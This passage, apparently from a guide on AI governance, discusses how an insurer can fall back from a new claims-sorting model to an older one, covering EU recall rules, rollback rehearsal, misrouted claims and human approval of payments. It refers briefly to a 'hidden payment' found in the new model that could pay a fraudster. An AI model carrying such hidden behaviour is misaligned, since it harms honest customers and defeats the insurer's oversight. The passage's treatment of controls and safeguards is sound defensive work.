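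National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act for high-risk systems in the EU. The Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching new users, from recall, which includes disabling one already in use. Only a recall would switch off a model the insurer was already running.

### Falling back to the incumbent

The insurer can return to the old model only if it still exists. Before the switch, the insurer should get its supplier to promise to keep the old model available for a fixed period, such as six months, and it should store the model's instructions, settings and reference documents. If it keeps sending a small share of claims to the old model, it will know that the model still works and can continue to compare it with the new one. It is also worth rehearsing the rollback, because in Qin and colleagues' simulation, rollback succeeded in only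 79.8 per cent of the cases where a skill had drifted after activation.

The written plan should name the events that trigger a fallback and the person who can order one before any investigation is complete. It should also set a date for the retest, because a fallback benefits the incumbent's supplier, which might raise a false alarm to win back the account. The evidence for the incumbent may have expired in the meantime, for instance if the insurer has introduced a type of policy that the old model never handled.

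Switching models does not correct past decisions. If the insurer sorts 1,000 claims a week and discovers a hidden payment after ten weeks, the candidate will have sorted 10,000 claims. The candidate sorts 890 claims per thousand correctly and the incumbent sorts 920, so about 300 more claims will have gone to the wrong queue. Staff could start by rechecking the claims sent to the fraud team, where honest customers may still be waiting for their money.

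Sometimes the supplier has already withdrawn the incumbent. The insurer could then send every claim to human adjusters, which is slow and expensive, or keep the candidate under restrictions. Srivastava points out that limiting a system to a small share of cases reduces the scale of the harm but does not prevent it in those cases. A candidate that sorted only 5 per cent of claims could still pay a fraudster the same day. Holding every immediate payment until a person has approved it would prevent that, provided the insurer has confirmed, by testing with seeded faults, that the approvers catch bad payments.
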